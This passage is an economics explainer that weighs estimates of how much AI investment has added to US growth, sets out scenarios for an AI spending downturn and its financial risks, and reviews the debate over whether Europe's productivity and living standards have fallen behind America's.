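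### Why other estimates are much larger

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI investment added 1.3 percentage points to American growth over three quarters. According to Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, that was about 65% of total growth of roughly 2%. The number matches Furman's 1.3% only by coincidence, since Slok's figure is a contribution to growth, whereas Furman's is extra spending before he subtracts imports.

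Software and computers account for most of Slok's estimate, but Furman's simulation leaves out software. Some of the software Slok counts, such as payroll systems, has little to do with AI, and companies would have bought more of it each year even without an AI boom. Furman avoids counting such growth by including only spending above an earlier trend.

Slok's estimate of 1.3 points also seems too large to exclude imports. If half of it came from American-made software and half from hardware, of which 85% was imported, subtracting imports would leave only about 0.75 points. So imports could explain a large part of the gap between his estimate and Furman's, but the choice of items and the comparison with a trend also matter.

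S&P Global found a moderate effect, estimating that American GDP was about 0.5 percentage points larger in the second quarter of 2025 because spending had risen above its 2011–2022 trend. That is more than Furman's estimate for data centers a year later, but S&P Global also counted power construction, software, and research and development. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) find that AI investment in the first three quarters of 2025 contributed less to GDP growth than to total demand.

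Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth. The share was so high partly because the economy was growing slowly. For example, a contribution of 0.55 percentage points would be 92% of growth if GDP grew by 0.6%, but 28% if GDP grew by 2%.

Furman reasoned that without AI, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, so other industries would have grown more, perhaps enough to make up half of the lost growth. He therefore didn't conclude that growth would have been close to zero. The columnist Matthew Yglesias similarly objects in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026) that subtracting data center construction from growth assumes that nothing else in the economy would have changed.

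Furman's simulation is therefore more useful than Slok's figure for estimating the cost of a downturn, because it subtracts imports and allows interest rates to respond. Its weakness is its treatment of the financial system, which could turn a modest loss of spending into a much larger one.

### Scenarios for a downturn

The forecasts of what a downturn would do rest on very different assumptions.

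| Forecaster | What goes wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Furman | Data center boom ends and AI share gains disappear | American growth 0.5 points lower in the first year, 0.25 in the second |
| Capital Economics | AI investment retreats | American growth about 0.3 points lower |
| OECD | Share prices fall further, investors demand more compensation for risk, and energy prices stay high | World growth 0.7 points lower in 2027, 0.6 in 2028 |
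| Bloomberg | American shares fall 20%, uncertainty jumps, credit becomes more expensive, and data center investment pauses | World GDP 1.3% lower in the first year, American growth close to zero |

The OECD published its scenario in December 2026. Its main forecast is for the world economy to grow 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). Subtracting the reductions reported in The News International's *OECD flags two major threats to the world’s economy* (2026) gives growth of about 2.6% in 2027 and 2.7% in 2028 in the scenario. By the end of 2028, the world economy would be about 1.3% smaller than in the main forecast.

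Only part of that loss is due to AI. The published totals also include the effect of expensive energy, which reduces growth whatever happens to technology shares. Yicai's *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？OECD这么估算* (2026) reports that the OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, also stressed that the organization does not expect this scenario to happen.

In the same article, Bloomberg analyst Ana Galvao estimates that the Bloomberg scenario would cause a first-year loss of about $1.6 trillion worldwide, and says the loss could be larger if the shock disrupted banks. If American growth fell from the OECD's forecast of 2.4% to nearly zero, the loss would be more than four times what Furman's model gives. A 20% fall in share prices is smaller than some past crashes, so the larger loss probably comes from assuming that uncertainty and expensive credit would hurt companies well outside the AI industry.

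The International Monetary Fund also warned in its October 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report* that weaker AI investment or profits could reduce the value of assets tied to the sector, according to EconoTimes.

Capital Economics is less worried about the United States. Stephen Brown, its chief North America economist, says data centers take a long time to build, so developers would probably finish the projects they have started even if they planned fewer new ones. Technology companies have also hired little during the boom, which leaves fewer jobs to cut. But Brown's argument depends on businesses and households continuing to want more AI services. If a capability stall made customers lose interest, developers would have less reason to finish their projects.

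A rough calculation supports the firm's figure of 0.3 points. *The macro implications of the AI investment boom* (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2025 analysts expected the five largest cloud companies to have capital spending of $465 billion in 2026, and that they now expect $892 billion. A drop back to $465 billion would remove $427 billion, or about 1.3% of American GDP. If 75% of that spending would have gone to imports, the direct loss of American output would be about 0.3% of GDP. The loss would be smaller if some of the canceled projects were abroad.

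Foreign suppliers would lose the other $320 billion or so in sales, so imports would limit US losses in a bust, just as they have limited the US benefit from the boom. Neil Shearing, the group chief economist at Capital Economics, expects Taiwan and South Korea to suffer more than the United States because they make much of the equipment. Their economies are far smaller, so the same loss of sales would be a much larger share of their GDP.

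### How it compares with 2001

The closest precedent is the investment boom of the late 1990s, when telephone and internet companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than customers needed. That spending peaked at 1.2% of GDP in 2000, according to *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom* (Slok, 2026). The collapse that followed helped push the United States into a recession, its mildest since the Second World War. Slok reports that analysts expect the largest cloud companies to spend about 3% of GDP a year from 2027 to 2029.

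AI investment is much larger than telecommunications investment was in the earlier boom, but a fall might have a similar direct effect on American output because the United States now imports more of the equipment. Shearing notes that American factories played a larger role in the earlier boom. The table shows the effect of halving each kind of investment. The 30% import share for telecommunications is an illustrative assumption.

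| | Telecommunications in 2000 | Large cloud companies in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment before the fall | 1.2% of GDP | 3% of GDP |
| Loss of investment if it halves | 0.6% of GDP | 1.5% of GDP |
| Import share | 30% | 75% |
| Direct loss of American output | 0.4% of GDP | 0.4% of GDP |

The direct loss was only a small part of the 2001 downturn. American GDP grew by about 4% in 2000 but only 1% in 2001. The S&P 500 lost almost half its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Although the recession was mild, unemployment kept rising for more than a year after it ended and reached 6.3% in June 2003. Companies in many industries had overinvested in computers, and the terrorist attacks of September 2001 also hurt the economy.

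The Federal Reserve responded to the 2001 downturn by cutting its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% within a year. It might find this harder now, because inflation is above its target and investors expect it to raise rates in December 2026. But a collapse in AI spending would reduce inflation, which would give the Federal Reserve more room to cut.

By some measures, investment is close to its level before that bust. A Federal Reserve note found that in early 2026, investment in equipment and intellectual property, which includes software, was slightly below its 2000 peak as a share of GDP. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports that the note also mentioned the fiber that companies left unused after the 1990s boom, but did not predict that AI data centers would also go unused.

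Housing is a more worrying comparison. Residential investment peaked at 6.6% of GDP in 2005, more than twice the share analysts expect for AI investment. The crisis that followed was severe largely because banks had financed housing with too much debt. How severe an AI downturn is could therefore depend more on who has lent to the industry than on how much the industry spends.

### Debt and linked financing

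The shift from funding AI investment with profits to funding it with debt could make a downturn worse. By May 2026 the largest AI companies had raised more than $100 billion of new debt, according to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog. They had also made hundreds of billions of dollars in lease commitments that won't appear on their balance sheets for years. Investors may underestimate how much a company owes until its revenue disappoints.

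Van Nieuwerburgh notes that many of these arrangements depend on a single large tenant. If a developer builds a data center for one AI company and that company leaves, the developer may struggle to find another tenant that needs so much computing power. Several lenders could then take losses at once.

The equipment is also poor collateral. The OECD estimates that the performance per dollar of leading AI chips has improved by 49% a year. At that rate, a dollar buys 2.2 times as much computing power after two years, so a two-year-old chip should be worth at most about 45% of its original price, and a three-year-old chip at most about 30%.

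A company that borrows $7 billion to buy $10 billion of chips and repays $1 billion a year still owes $5 billion after two years, but by then the chips may be worth only $4.5 billion. This shortfall has mattered little while chips have been scarce, because even old chips have rented for high prices. In an investment downturn, the scarcity could end just as lenders want their money back. Companies might then sell or rent out chips cheaply, which would reduce the value of other borrowers' collateral.

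The OECD also warns about circular financing, in which AI companies and their suppliers fund one another. A chip maker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports higher sales and the developer gets more compute, but neither has gained a paying customer for AI. If the developer doesn't earn enough from outside customers, the chip maker could lose its investment and future orders.

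Share ownership could also amplify the effects of a fall in AI investment. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT came out. Bad news about AI can therefore reduce the wealth of households that never chose to invest in it, for example through retirement funds that track the whole market. But rich households own most shares, so their spending would probably fall most.

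*Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026) finds that consumption has become more responsive to share wealth over time. It concludes that falls in the S&P 500 of 25%, 35% and 50% could each reduce spending enough to affect the business cycle. There have been five falls of more than 25% since the middle of the 20th century. If consumption falls by 2.7 cents for each dollar of lost share wealth, a $10 trillion loss would reduce it by $270 billion, or about 0.8% of GDP. A severe crash could therefore do far more damage to the economy than the loss of data center construction.

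A fall in AI investment would not necessarily cause a financial crisis. In *Too Many Thoughts on AI-Driven Spending and the U.S. Macroeconomy*, Bivens accepts that AI spending could reverse quickly but does not yet expect an AI-driven financial crisis. Shearing also distinguishes today's boom from the housing bubble. An investor who loses money on shares may spend less, but a bank that loses too much has to cut lending to companies and households that had nothing to do with AI.

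### What could replace AI investment

The strongest argument for a milder outcome is that AI has been competing with other industries for money, workers and electricity. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, according to Furman. Over the past year, real spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell by 13%, and spending on factories fell by 22%.

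That drop in other investment equals about 0.7% of GDP, a little more than half of the extra spending on data centers. If AI caused all of the drop, a lasting fall in AI investment could eventually free enough resources to reverse much of it. But high interest rates and weak demand for offices probably explain some of the drop, so not all of that investment would return.

Some resources could move quickly to other uses. An electrician who wires data centers can also wire factories or apartment buildings, and a utility can sell the same power to another customer. Chips are harder to reuse outside AI, but they could become cheaper to rent, which could help smaller companies and universities that can't afford them now. Shareholders in AI companies would still bear their losses.

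Lower interest rates would most help industries that borrow heavily to invest, such as housing. But lower rates take time to work, because builders still need land, permits and buyers before starting new homes. AI companies can cancel chip orders faster than other industries can plan new projects, so output could dip for a year or more even if the economy eventually made good use of all the resources AI companies had given up.

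The government could support demand in the meantime. Bivens recommends the standard response to a recession, usually lower interest rates, tax cuts or more public spending. But the OECD warns that governments have less room to borrow after helping people with energy costs, and many households have been using up their savings to keep spending. Both would make a downturn harder to absorb than its direct effect on GDP suggests.

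## Has Europe really stagnated beside the United States?

Europe has grown more slowly than the United States, but it hasn't stagnated. GDP per person in the European Union rose by about half between 1995 and 2024, after adjusting for inflation. American output per hour has grown faster than Europe's, especially since 2019, but it is much less clear that Europeans have become poorer relative to Americans. Economists mostly agree on the figures but disagree about which ones measure living standards.

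### From 90% to 65%

In July 2025 Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told an audience in Dublin that Europe had gone from 90% of American GDP to 65% in 10 or 15 years (Lutz 2025, *Jamie Dimon gets real with Europe*). At Davos six months later he said it had fallen to 70% rather than 65%, according to Money.ca.

Many others have made similar claims. Sternberg's 2026 Wall Street Journal column, *What Happens When Europeans Find Out How Poor They Are?*, contrasts American GDP of $94,400 per person with $65,300 in Germany and $52,000 in France. The Kent Clark Center's *Is Europe in Decline?* quotes an influential 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. By Draghi's figures, the EU's GDP was a little over 15% below America's in 2002 and 30% below it in 2023, at 2015 prices.

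The most dramatic comparisons use market exchange rates. Suppose Europe produces €10 trillion of goods and services in each of two years. If the euro falls from $1.40 in the first year to $1.10 in the second, Europe's output measured in dollars drops from $14 trillion to $11 trillion, even though Europeans are making as much as before.

The economist Paul Krugman rejects this measure for that reason. He writes in *Europe v America* that, at market exchange rates, the EU economy was slightly larger than the American one in 2007, but the American economy was about 50% larger by 2024. That would put the EU at about 67% of American GDP. Dimon's 65% is close to that, so he was probably using market exchange rates too.

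Purchasing power parity (PPP) corrects for differences in price levels. Ackerman (2026), in *Europe's productivity keeps outpacing the US*, uses Britain as an example. In 2024, $100 bought £78.20 on the currency market, but goods that cost $100 in the United States cost £66.40 in Britain. Converting British output to dollars at the second rate makes it about 18% larger than at the first. By this method, the EU economy was slightly smaller than America's in both 2007 and 2024.

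Market exchange rates affect what Europe can buy abroad. A European company pays for Nvidia's chips in dollars, so a weak euro makes them more expensive. But most of what Europeans buy comes from Europe, so the exchange rate is a poor guide to how well they live.

### More people and more hours

Total GDP also rises with population. If the American population grew by 0.7% a year and Europe's by 0.2%, American GDP would grow about 10% more over 20 years, even if output per person grew equally fast in both. America's population did grow faster, so Draghi's gap in GDP per person, measured at PPP, widened only from 31% to 34% over roughly two decades.

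In the speech *European productivity and standard of living*, the president of Germany's central bank compares growth per person with growth per hour (Nagel, 2025). The last row of the table follows from the other two.

| Growth from 1995 to 2024, after inflation | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 61% | 39% |
| GDP per person | 58% | 50% |
| Hours worked per person | −2% | +8% |

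Output per hour grew by about 1.7% a year in the United States and 1.1% in the EU. GDP per person grew at more similar rates because more Europeans took jobs. Up to 2019, it grew by 45% in the United States and 44% in the EU. But Europe can't keep making up for slow productivity growth by adding workers, because it will eventually run out of people who want jobs but don't have them.

The result also depends on which countries count as Europe. GDP per person grew by only 40% in the euro area. The EU figure is higher partly because it includes Poland and other fast-growing eastern countries that don't use the euro.

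Hours worked also affect the level of income. In *Made in Europe*, a speech she gave as a member of the ECB's Executive Board, Schnabel (2026) reports that an American employee works around 40 more days a year than one in the euro area. If Europeans worked as many hours as Americans and produced as much per hour as they do now, GDP per person in the euro area would be 21% higher, closing about two-thirds of the gap with the United States. This may be an overestimate, since people who work longer can get tired and less productive. The difference in hours also doesn't explain why output per hour has grown more slowly in Europe.

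That slower growth has been most striking since the pandemic. A chart in the ECB's *Navigating stormy waters* (2026), Schnabel's farewell speech, compares output per hour with its level at the end of 2019. *The Fiscal-Policy Divergence* (ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS, 2026) reports a rise of roughly 17% in the United States, but only 4.6% in euro area industry and 3.6% in services. "Stagnation" fairly describes growth that slow. It fits even better in Germany, where GDP per person fell by 1.5% from 2019 to 2024. It doesn't fit Spain, Portugal or Greece, which have recently been among Europe's faster-growing economies.

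### The Richmond Fed's puzzle

*Understanding the Debate on the US-Europe Paradox* (Yeh, 2026), a brief from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, describes a puzzle that remains after correcting for prices, population and hours worked. The GDP of European countries has stayed fairly constant relative to America's since 2001 when measured at current PPP, but American GDP has grown much faster when measured at constant national prices.

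Current PPP compares the economies each year at that year's prices. The constant-price method starts from a single year's price levels and then applies each country's own growth after inflation. Ackerman's figures for 17 Western European countries show how much the results can differ.

| Western Europe's GDP as a share of America's | 2004 | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At current PPP | 98% | 98% | 99% |
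| At constant 2021 prices | 114% | 106% | 96% |

Western Europe fell behind the United States by almost 0.9% a year under the second method and not at all under the first. Draghi, like most people who worry about European decline, relies mainly on growth at constant prices.

### What cheaper computers do to GDP

Yeh attributes the puzzle to the American boom in information technology. A simplified version of an example Krugman uses shows how the boom explains it.

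Suppose America and Europe each produce goods worth 100. America makes 10 computers, which cost 1 each, and other goods worth 90. Europe makes only other goods, and it trades 5 worth of them for 5 American computers. American computer makers then double their output, and competition halves the price of a computer.

| | Before | After, at the old prices | After, at current prices |
|---|---|---|---|
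| American computers | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Other American goods | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| American GDP | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| European GDP | 100 | 100 | 100 |

America has grown by 10% at the old prices, while Europe hasn't grown at all. It is also correct that the two economies are still the same size at current prices.

Europeans are better off, though, because the 5 they spend on computers now buys 10 computers instead of 5. Americans also have 10 instead of 5. At the old prices, each side's consumption has risen from 100 to 105. America produced all the extra computers, but Europe got half of the benefit.

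Krugman, in *Modeling the US-Europe Paradox (Very Wonkish)*, reaches the same result with algebra. People everywhere spend a share τ of their income on technology, and only America makes it. Productivity grows at a rate ρ in technology and not at all in other industries. Then:

measured American growth = 2τρ

growth in real wages, in both America and Europe = τρ

The factor of 2 appears because America makes all of the world's technology but has half of the world's income. In the computer example, τ is 5%, so technology is 10% of the American economy.

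The example can also explain why Western Europe seems to have been so far ahead in 2004. At the new prices, America's original 10 computers were worth 0.5 each and its other goods 90, for a total of 95, while Europe's original output was worth 100. Using the new prices for both years would therefore suggest that Europe started 5% ahead and then lost its lead, although the two economies were equal at the prices people actually paid.

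Krugman thinks something like this has happened with the Netherlands. In *Europe Versus America* (2026), he notes that Dutch output per hour in 2000 was slightly higher than America's at that year's prices, but 25% higher at constant 2020 prices. He doubts that anyone in 2000 believed Dutch workers were that much more productive.

There is good evidence for the mechanism. Krugman's *Challenging the Narrative of European Decline* cites Chicago Fed research finding that information technology makes up only 8% of American value added but accounts for almost half of productivity growth since the late 1980s. Output per hour in computer manufacturing has risen more than 14-fold since 1988, while in hospitals it has barely changed. The gain made computers cheaper rather than raising computer workers' pay 14-fold relative to nurses' pay.

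But the mechanism may be too small to explain the whole puzzle. Its effect on relative growth each year is roughly:

(American technology share − European technology share) × yearly fall in the relative price of technology

If technology makes up 8% of the American economy and 4% of Western Europe's, technology prices would have to fall by more than 20% a year relative to other prices to explain a difference of 0.9 points a year. Even if Western Europe made no technology at all, they would have to fall by about 11% a year. Computer prices have fallen that fast, but the sector also includes software and services whose prices are much steadier. So some of the difference probably comes from how statisticians measure prices.

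### How statisticians measure prices

Suppose a phone maker replaces last year's model with one that is twice as good and costs the same. A national statistician who adjusts for quality may record this as a halving of the price, which raises measured growth. A PPP survey compares the new phone's price in Paris with its price in Chicago on the same date, so it doesn't measure the improvement since last year.

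Aghion, Bergeaud and Garicano explain in *The Mismeasurement of Europe's Productivity* that the two methods also use different baskets of goods. A national price index can follow whatever bread people in that country buy, such as baguettes in France. A PPP survey needs products that are comparable in both countries, and these may not be typical of either. Comparing the price of Brie in Paris with that of cheddar in Chicago would be meaningless, but pricing Brie in both cities would mean using a product that is niche in the United States.

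These differences have added up. Aghion and colleagues took the PPP between France and the United States in 1995 and updated it using each country's inflation. The result tracked the official PPP until about 2005, but by 2024 the two were nearly 20% apart. They also cite a 2026 note by the economist Robert Inklaar, who matched similar categories of goods across the two methods and still found a large gap. The gap came from the specific products in each category, not from how much weight each category had. This is evidence that America's larger technology sector isn't the whole explanation.

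It doesn't show which method is wrong. Ackerman puts more emphasis than Krugman on differences in how national statistical agencies calculate growth. If American statisticians made larger quality adjustments than Europeans for the same products, American growth would look faster even if nothing else differed. An extra 0.3 percentage points of measured growth a year would add up to almost 8% over 25 years. Aghion and colleagues accept that the size of the productivity gap is uncertain, but argue that no proposed quality adjustment comes close to eliminating the gap.

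### Does slower growth mean Europe is falling behind?

Krugman (2026), *European vs. U.S. Economic Performance*, accepts that European productivity has grown more slowly but denies that this has made Europeans poorer relative to Americans. At current PPP, the value produced by an hour of work in the euro area was about 86% of the US level in 2000 and about 87% in 2024. Krugman concludes that the gap has, if anything, narrowed somewhat over 25 years.

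Aghion and colleagues reply that a series at current purchasing power parities (PPPs) doesn't measure growth, because the prices used in the comparison change every year. They illustrate this with output per hour in France and the United States.

| Yearly growth in output per hour | France | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for each country's own inflation | 0.85% | 1.93% |
| Converted at current PPP, including inflation | 3.75% | 3.89% |

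The American figure in the second row is 1.93% plus about 2% inflation. Adding the same American inflation to France's real growth gives only about 2.8%, which is 0.9 points below the French figure in that row. The gap arises because the PPP moved more than the two countries' inflation rates would predict. Aghion and colleagues argue that these 0.9 points contain no information about growth in French output.

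They are right about production. Economists should use constant prices to measure how quickly workers have learned to produce more, so constant prices are also better for measuring what AI adds to productivity. But the extra 0.9 points could still contain information about living standards. In the computer example, the equivalent adjustment reflects the falling price of computers, which lets Europeans buy more of them.

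Europeans gain more when American companies pass on their savings through lower prices. If the price of computers had fallen by only a quarter, American GDP at current prices would have risen to 105, and the 5 that Europeans spend would have bought 6.7 computers instead of 10. Aghion and colleagues believe America's technological lead has raised American wages and profits, and that the gap with Europe is widening every year.

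Krugman replies that wages and profits together make up GDP, so a widening gap should appear in GDP at current PPP, and it doesn't. He also offers evidence that doesn't rely on PPP. Before adjusting for inflation, which was slightly lower in Europe, average household income grew by 3.1% a year in the Netherlands from 2000 to 2021 and by 3.3% in the United States. But the Netherlands is only one country, and Draghi's report finds that disposable income per person in the EU as a whole has grown only about half as much as in the United States since 2000, after inflation.

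The computer example leaves out other ways Europe might lose by not making technology. Silicon Continent's *European stagnation is real* argues that American lawyers, doctors and managers benefit from working near the companies that make their tools. Technology companies also tend to settle where others already are, so Europe may miss the next industry because it missed the last one. Krugman notes that California's measured productivity growth has exceeded the rest of the country's by more than America's has exceeded Europe's, yet Texans don't worry about falling behind. The comparison is useful, but it makes Europe's position look better than it is. Texans, unlike Europeans, can move to California for a better-paid job without a visa, and Californians' federal taxes help pay for their public services.

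Leusder (2026), in *Eurosclerosis or US Decline?*, argues that most of the popular claims of European decline, including Dimon's, fail basic checks. He takes Draghi's more careful claim about decline since 1995 more seriously, but thinks economists may lack the data to be confident in either direction. The two economies differ in structure, their statisticians use different methods, and nobody knows the size or direction of the resulting errors. Leusder notes that even the economist Olivier Blanchard has admitted to "total confusion" about the methods.

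*On the US-EU Debate*, an essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, objects to both measures. It argues that treating America as the world's only producer of technology is too simple, because companies in Taiwan and China make much of the hardware that American firms design. It also questions whether PPP surveys can capture differences in quality, such as the reliability of trains or hospitals.

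Yeh takes a middle position. He writes that economists don't dispute the two sets of figures, but that the figures alone don't show whether Europe is in decline. The answer depends on assumptions about who has gained from the American technology boom. That seems right, so neither a flat line at current PPP nor a falling one at constant prices settles the argument. Direct evidence on what households can buy would be more useful.

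### The typical household

Comparing average incomes can be misleading about typical households because the rich receive a larger share of income in the United States than in the euro area. According to Schnabel, the top 10% of earners receive around 37% of national income after taxes in the United States and 27% in the euro area. The average income of the other 90% is therefore 70% of the overall average in the United States and 81% in the euro area. If average income is about 32% higher in the United States, as Schnabel's calculation on working hours implies, the average for the bottom 90% is only about 14% higher.

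The typical American has also gained less than GDP suggests. INET's essay reports that, after inflation, median weekly earnings in the United States have risen by only 10.5% since 2000 and median household income by 16.7%.

Schnabel adds that GDP per person in the median American state and the median euro area country has grown at about the same pace. This comparison is weaker evidence about typical people because it gives Malta as much weight as Germany. Many small euro area countries started out poor and have been catching up quickly.

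The Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business put two statements to its panel of European economists in 2026. The table shows their answers, weighted by confidence.

| Statement | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median European's income has fallen substantially relative to the median American's over the past 25 years | 50% | Almost 20% | About a third |
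| The median European's living standards are not substantially lower than the median American's | 47% | 22% | 31% |

Some of the disagreement was over the word "substantially". Chicago Booth Review's *Is Europe Falling Behind the US?* reports that Christian Leuz agreed with the first statement but called the decline modest after adjusting for taxes, inflation and purchasing power parity. Carol Propper disagreed, partly because median incomes in formerly communist countries have grown considerably.

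On living standards, Lubos Pastor pointed to Europe's smaller homes, fewer cars and lack of air conditioning. Silvana Tenreyro gave more weight to Europe's longer life expectancy and lower rates of homicide and overdose deaths. They disagree about what makes a good life, which no adjustment to GDP can resolve.

But the panel also disagreed about basic facts. In comments published by the Kent Clark Center, Kjetil Storesletten put median disposable income in the United States at roughly twice Europe's. Per Strömberg estimated that disposable income in the EU was about 35% lower at purchasing power parity, which would make the American figure about 54% higher. He thought the gap was about the same size as in the early 2000s, though it had widened for Germany and Italy and narrowed for Sweden and Poland.

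## Why did American productivity grow faster, and is AI widening the gap?

American productivity has grown faster than Europe's mainly because the United States made more information technology and used it better. In several studies, the technology sector itself accounts for about two-thirds of the gap in growth. The United States is now far ahead in AI investment too, and its workers use AI more than Europeans do. But the direct effect of AI use on the productivity gap so far is probably less than 1% of output.

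### The technology sector

The studies of the technology sector measure growth at constant prices, which show a larger American lead than current prices do. Mario Draghi's report, *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), finds that, excluding the technology sector, productivity grew about as fast in the EU as in the United States over the previous twenty years.

*Revisiting the European performance gap vis-à-vis the United States* (Bunel, Clymo and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much faster France would have grown from 2000 to 2019 if each of its industries had matched the productivity growth of the same American industry. Three industries accounted for 68% of the difference: computers and electrical equipment, communications, and IT. The European Central Bank also attributes two-thirds of the gap between the EU and the United States to high-tech sectors, according to *European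 Economic Growth in the Age of AI* (Meyers, 2025).

A small sector can matter this much if its productivity grows quickly. Suppose technology makes up 8% of the American economy and its productivity grows by 8% a year, while in Europe it makes up 4% and its productivity grows by 5%. Technology then adds 0.64 percentage points a year to American productivity growth and 0.20 to Europe's. Doubling the size of Europe's sector would close less than half of that gap unless the sector's productivity also grew faster.

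The largest companies account for much less of the productivity gap. Jonathan Dupont and Rafi Pollack-Joyce estimate in Encompass' *AI can still be a headwind for the EU economy* that 13 American technology giants explain only about a fifth of it. The higher figures cover whole industries, including thousands of smaller firms.

### Technology in other industries

American firms outside the technology sector also made better use of computers. In the French comparison, the next largest contributions came from wholesale and retail trade and from administrative support, where American firms rely more on IT. Meyers reports that productivity in services grew 3.2% a year in the United States from 1995 to 2005 but only 0.9% a year in Europe. Over the ten years, that adds up to 37% in the United States and 9% in Europe.

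Better management seems to be an important reason American productivity grew faster. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that American-owned businesses in Europe had higher management scores than other firms there, and that these scores accounted for most of their higher returns from IT. European laws and energy prices can't explain the difference, because the American-owned businesses faced them too.

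### Firms, finance, markets and energy

European rules can make it expensive to shrink or close a business. Silicon Continent's *Can AI solve Europe’s problems?* gives the example of Spain, where a company that lays off a group of workers owes each of them 20 days' pay per year of service, up to a year's pay, and must fund at least six months of help finding new jobs. It also reports that in Germany, works councils, which represent employees, have held up some AI projects for months.

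Such costs discourage risky projects most. Suppose a new product has a 30% chance of earning €10 million, and the company must close the unit if the product fails. If closure costs €1 million, the company gains €2.3 million on average. If closure costs €4 million, the average gain falls to €0.2 million.

Europe has fewer large new companies than the United States. Draghi's report notes that no EU company worth more than €100 billion was built from scratch in the last fifty years, while all six American companies then worth more than €1 trillion were founded in that period. Car makers have dominated the EU's top three spenders on research for two decades, whereas in the United States technology companies replaced the car and drug makers that used to lead.

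Meyers reports that companies also get their financing differently, with loans providing 89% of it in Europe and 25% in the United States. A bank gets back at most its loan plus interest, so it can't profit from lending to ten start-ups if nine of them fail. A shareholder who invests equally in all ten doubles their money if the tenth's value grows twentyfold. Nearly 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

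The EU has 440 million consumers, but a company that wants to reach them all still faces different national rules. Draghi argues that this drives growing companies abroad and leaves European investors with fewer projects to finance. The shortage of risk capital is therefore partly a result of the fragmented market, so the effects of the two can't simply be added together.

Energy prices are a weaker explanation for the long-running productivity gap. In 2024, European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones and four to five times as much for natural gas. That hurts factories and data centers, but the gap began to open in the mid-1990s, long before Europe lost most of its Russian gas. Expensive energy also explains little of why Europe fell behind in software.

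### From catching up to falling behind

Philippe Aghion, a Nobel laureate in economics, places these explanations in a longer history in an interview with Simon Johnson, *Why Is Europe's Economy Falling Short?* (2026). From 1945 to the late 1980s, GDP per person in today's eurozone was catching up with America's. Europe was rebuilding after the war and adopting technologies that had transformed the United States early in the twentieth century. Once it had caught up, it needed to invent more, and Aghion thinks its institutions were poorly suited to that.

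Postwar leaders designed European institutions to keep France and Germany at peace, and Aghion says the rules later became too restrictive. For example, the EU limits budget deficits to 3% of GDP even if a government is borrowing to invest in growth. Europe is still strong in basic research and accounts for 25% of the scientific citations in the world's breakthrough patents. But it has less venture capital than the US to turn discoveries into products, and no equivalent of DARPA, the American defense agency that funds risky research.

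Aghion doesn't think Europe has to give up its protections for workers. He admires the Danish system, which lets firms lay people off fairly easily but pays the unemployed 90% of their previous salary for two years, up to an income limit.

The productivity figures roughly fit his timing. By Draghi's figures, output per hour in the EU rose from 22% of the American level in 1945 to 95% in 1995, then fell below 80%. Bick and colleagues find that output per hour grew by 30% in Europe and 21% in the United States from 1980 to 1995. Over the next thirty years it grew by another 30% in the euro area but by 88% in the United States. The 88% figure may exaggerate the contrast. It is much higher than the 61% Nagel gives for almost the same period, probably because it covers only businesses.

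The end of catch-up growth can explain why Europe slowed down. But a country close to the frontier could still keep pace by quickly copying each new advance, so Aghion's account of why Europe fell behind also depends on Europe having been slow to use IT. The evidence from American-owned businesses supports that part, though it suggests the cause was management more than rules made in Brussels.

### AI investment

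Europe has had no boom in AI investment comparable to America's. Capital Economics found that eurozone imports of computers and related parts had stayed flat since late 2022, while America's had more than doubled (Investing.com, *Is Europe being left behind in the AI boom?*, 2025). Eurozone production of these goods had fallen by about 35%, so Europe wasn't making up the difference itself. Over three years, its spending on machinery and equipment had barely grown, compared with growth of about 15% in the United States.

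The gap in start-up funding is even larger. According to ING, AI start-ups in the United States received about 11 times as much investment as those in the EU in 2025. In *No US-style AI investment boom to drive EU growth* (2026), Oxford Economics expects planning rules and limited energy capacity to prevent an American-style investment boom, though the Nordic countries and parts of southern Europe could attract more data centers.

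However, Andersson, Colombo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From bricks to clicks* that broader digital investment in the euro area rose by just over 60% from 2014 to 2025, much faster than GDP. A similar American measure more than doubled. Most of the European investment went into software, data and research, which computer imports don't capture.

The difference in AI investment exaggerates how much Europe has lost so far, because most of the extra American spending went to imports. European firms can also get access to the technology by renting computing power instead of building data centers. They mostly rent it from American companies, which have 80% of Europe's cloud market, according to Euronews (2026). Much of the profit therefore goes to the United States.

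### AI use at work

The best comparison of AI use is the study by Bick and colleagues, accepted for the spring 2026 volume of the *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity*. They surveyed workers from a commercial online panel in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands. About 5,000 people per country took part in May and June 2025, and about 3,000 per country in January and February 2026. The design follows the earlier American survey by Deming, a co-author of the study.

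In early 2026, 43% of American workers said they used generative AI for their job. In the six European countries surveyed, the share ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain. Since the first survey, the share had risen by 3.6 percentage points in the United States but by only 0.1 to 1.1 points in Germany, France and Italy.

| Measure | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Workers using generative AI, early 2026 | 43% | 32% |
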